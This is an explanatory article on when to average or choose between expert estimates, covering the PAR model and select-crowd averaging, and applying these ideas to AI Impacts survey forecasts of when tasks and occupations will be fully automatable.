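Whether averaging two estimates is better than choosing one depends partly on how often they fall on opposite sides of the truth. Suppose the true value is 50. Estimates of 40 and 70 are wrong by 10 and 20, but their average of 55 is wrong by only 5. With estimates of 60 and 70, the average is wrong by 15, which is also the average of the two errors. Averaging therefore never does worse than choosing at random does on average, and it does better whenever the truth lies between the estimates.

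Choosing one judge's estimate can still be more accurate than averaging if someone can tell which judge is better. Soll and Larrick's PAR model is named for probability (the chance of picking the better judge), accuracy (the difference in accuracy between the judges) and redundancy (the extent to which the judges share errors). The next table assumes normally distributed errors and shows how often a person must identify the better judge for choosing to give a smaller average error than averaging.

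| Worse judge's typical error, relative to the better judge's | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | Averaging always wins | Averaging always wins | 78% |
| 1.5 times | Averaging always wins | 82% | 62% |
| 2 times | 88% | 68% | 57% |
| 3 times | 71% | 60% | 54% |

If one judge is 1.5 times as inaccurate as the other and their errors are independent, even someone who always knew which judge was better should average the two estimates. Choosing one judge works best when that judge is much better, the difference is easy to see, and the two share most of their errors. Soll and Larrick concluded that averaging was more effective across a wide range of common situations.

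People nevertheless tended to choose one estimate, and most participants would have been more accurate if they had always averaged. Earlier studies had found that people move, on average, only 20 to 30 percent of the way towards someone else's estimate. Soll and Larrick found that this average comes from a mixture of responses, although it looks like a consistent preference for one's own opinion. For example, someone who ignores the advice half the time and averages the other half moves 25 percent of the way on average, without ever giving the advice a weight of 25 percent.

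People's reluctance to average seems to depend on whose estimates they are combining. *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved* reports an experiment in which participants often ignored advice when revising their own estimates, but averaged when combining other people's. Both groups received the same feedback about the accuracy of past judgements. The researchers tested two popular explanations for the difference, that people know the reasons only for their own opinions and that they think they are better judges than others. Neither explanation adequately accounted for it.

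People also misjudge shared errors. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2009), participants estimated the calories in various foods, then revised their estimates after seeing other people's. Some saw a random selection of opinions, while others saw opinions that the researchers had picked for being close to the participant's own. Only the random opinions improved accuracy, but participants were more confident after seeing the similar ones, even though opinions selected for agreement provide almost no new information.

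### Averaging a few good judges

Someone who has many opinions can compromise between averaging them all and trusting one expert. In 2014, Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick proposed ranking the judges by some sign of ability, such as their accuracy on a few recent questions, and taking a simple average of the top five judges' estimates. *Are Crowds Wiser Than Individuals?*, from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, recommends this "select crowd" to people who can rank the opinions they receive.

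Mannes and colleagues tested the select-crowd method in simulations and on 90 existing data sets. Averaging everyone did badly when a few judges were much better than the rest, and relying on the best-ranked judge did badly when the judges were similar or the ranking was unreliable. The select crowd was accurate across a wide range of conditions. In three further experiments, people disliked averaging a whole crowd but were willing to use a select one.

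The formula for shared errors shows why five judges can be enough. If all the judges are equally good and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the average of five has a typical error only 10 percent larger than that of an unlimited crowd. With a correlation of 0.3, it is 21 percent larger. Leaving out everyone else therefore adds little error even when the ranking is useless, and can reduce it a great deal when many of the others are poor judges. The method also needs only a rough ranking, whereas the classical model turns small differences in performance on the seed questions into large differences in weight.

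### Two questions about full automation

Judgements from a panel can also conflict with each other. AI Impacts, a research organization, has repeatedly asked AI researchers when machines will be able to do everything that people do. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest published results, from 2,778 researchers surveyed in October 2023. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a 2024 survey, but its results were still unpublished in October 2025.

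Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Grace and colleagues converted each respondent's answers into a curve of probability over time and averaged the curves. This table shows when the average reaches 50 percent:

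| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task could also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, but in all three surveys it is more than 60 years later.

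In 2023 the survey randomly assigned the two questions to separate groups of 1,714 and 774 people, so no individual respondent contradicted themselves, but the gap between the groups is far too large for chance. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the answers before any curve fitting. When asked how many years it would take to reach a 50 percent probability, respondents gave a median of 20 years for all tasks and 70 years for all occupations. Other respondents received fixed dates and supplied the probabilities. Their median was 50 percent for all tasks within 40 years but only 10 percent for all occupations within 50 years.

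Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents in the other group first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then thought of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable, which may have brought difficult cases to mind. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. The question explicitly excluded deployment, but if respondents included it anyway, the two groups were estimating dates for different events.

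An analyst who wants one date could assume that the two questions have the same true answer and merge the results. One argument for merging is that analysts already combine answers to different wordings of the same question. On the question about tasks, respondents given fixed dates implied a 50 percent chance after 34 years, while those given fixed probabilities implied 17 years. Grace and colleagues combine both groups in their published date of 2047. Merging also limits the error from choosing the wrong question. If the true date lies between 2047 and 2116, the midpoint is wrong by at most 35 years, while either separate date could be wrong by up to 69.

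The argument fails if both dates are too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power give central estimates in the 2030s for artificial general intelligence, a related milestone. If full automation became feasible around then, moving from 2047 towards 2116 would increase the error.

Inverse-variance weights would be particularly misleading here because the sampling error depends on how many people received each question, not on which wording is better. Weighting the dates by the number of respondents gives 2068, while equal weights give about 2081. Sampling error is also a small part of the uncertainty. Applying the physicists' scale factor to two equally precise results would give 2081 ± 35 years. This describes the disagreement more realistically but still assumes that the errors lie on both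 sides of the truth.

Adamczewski published one attempt at merging. It fits a flexible curve exactly through each respondent's three answers, combines the curves from both questions, and takes their median instead of their average. The next table compares the result with the separate dates Adamczewski calculated by the original method. His date for occupations is 2110 instead of the published 2116.

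| Forecast | 20% probability | 50% probability | 80% probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Merged, using the median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The merged forecast reaches 80 percent earlier than either of the separate ones. Merging alone wouldn't produce a date outside their range, so the earlier date comes mainly from using the median, which reduces the influence of respondents who think full automation may take many centuries. Adamczewski is moderately confident that merging is an improvement, but has very low confidence that the median is better than the average.

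Adamczewski's main reason for merging is that reports of the survey quote the date for tasks far more often than the date for occupations, which makes researchers seem to expect full automation sooner than their answers as a whole imply. A merged date avoids this selective quoting but hides the disagreement between the two dates. An analyst can avoid both problems by publishing the two original dates next to the merged one.
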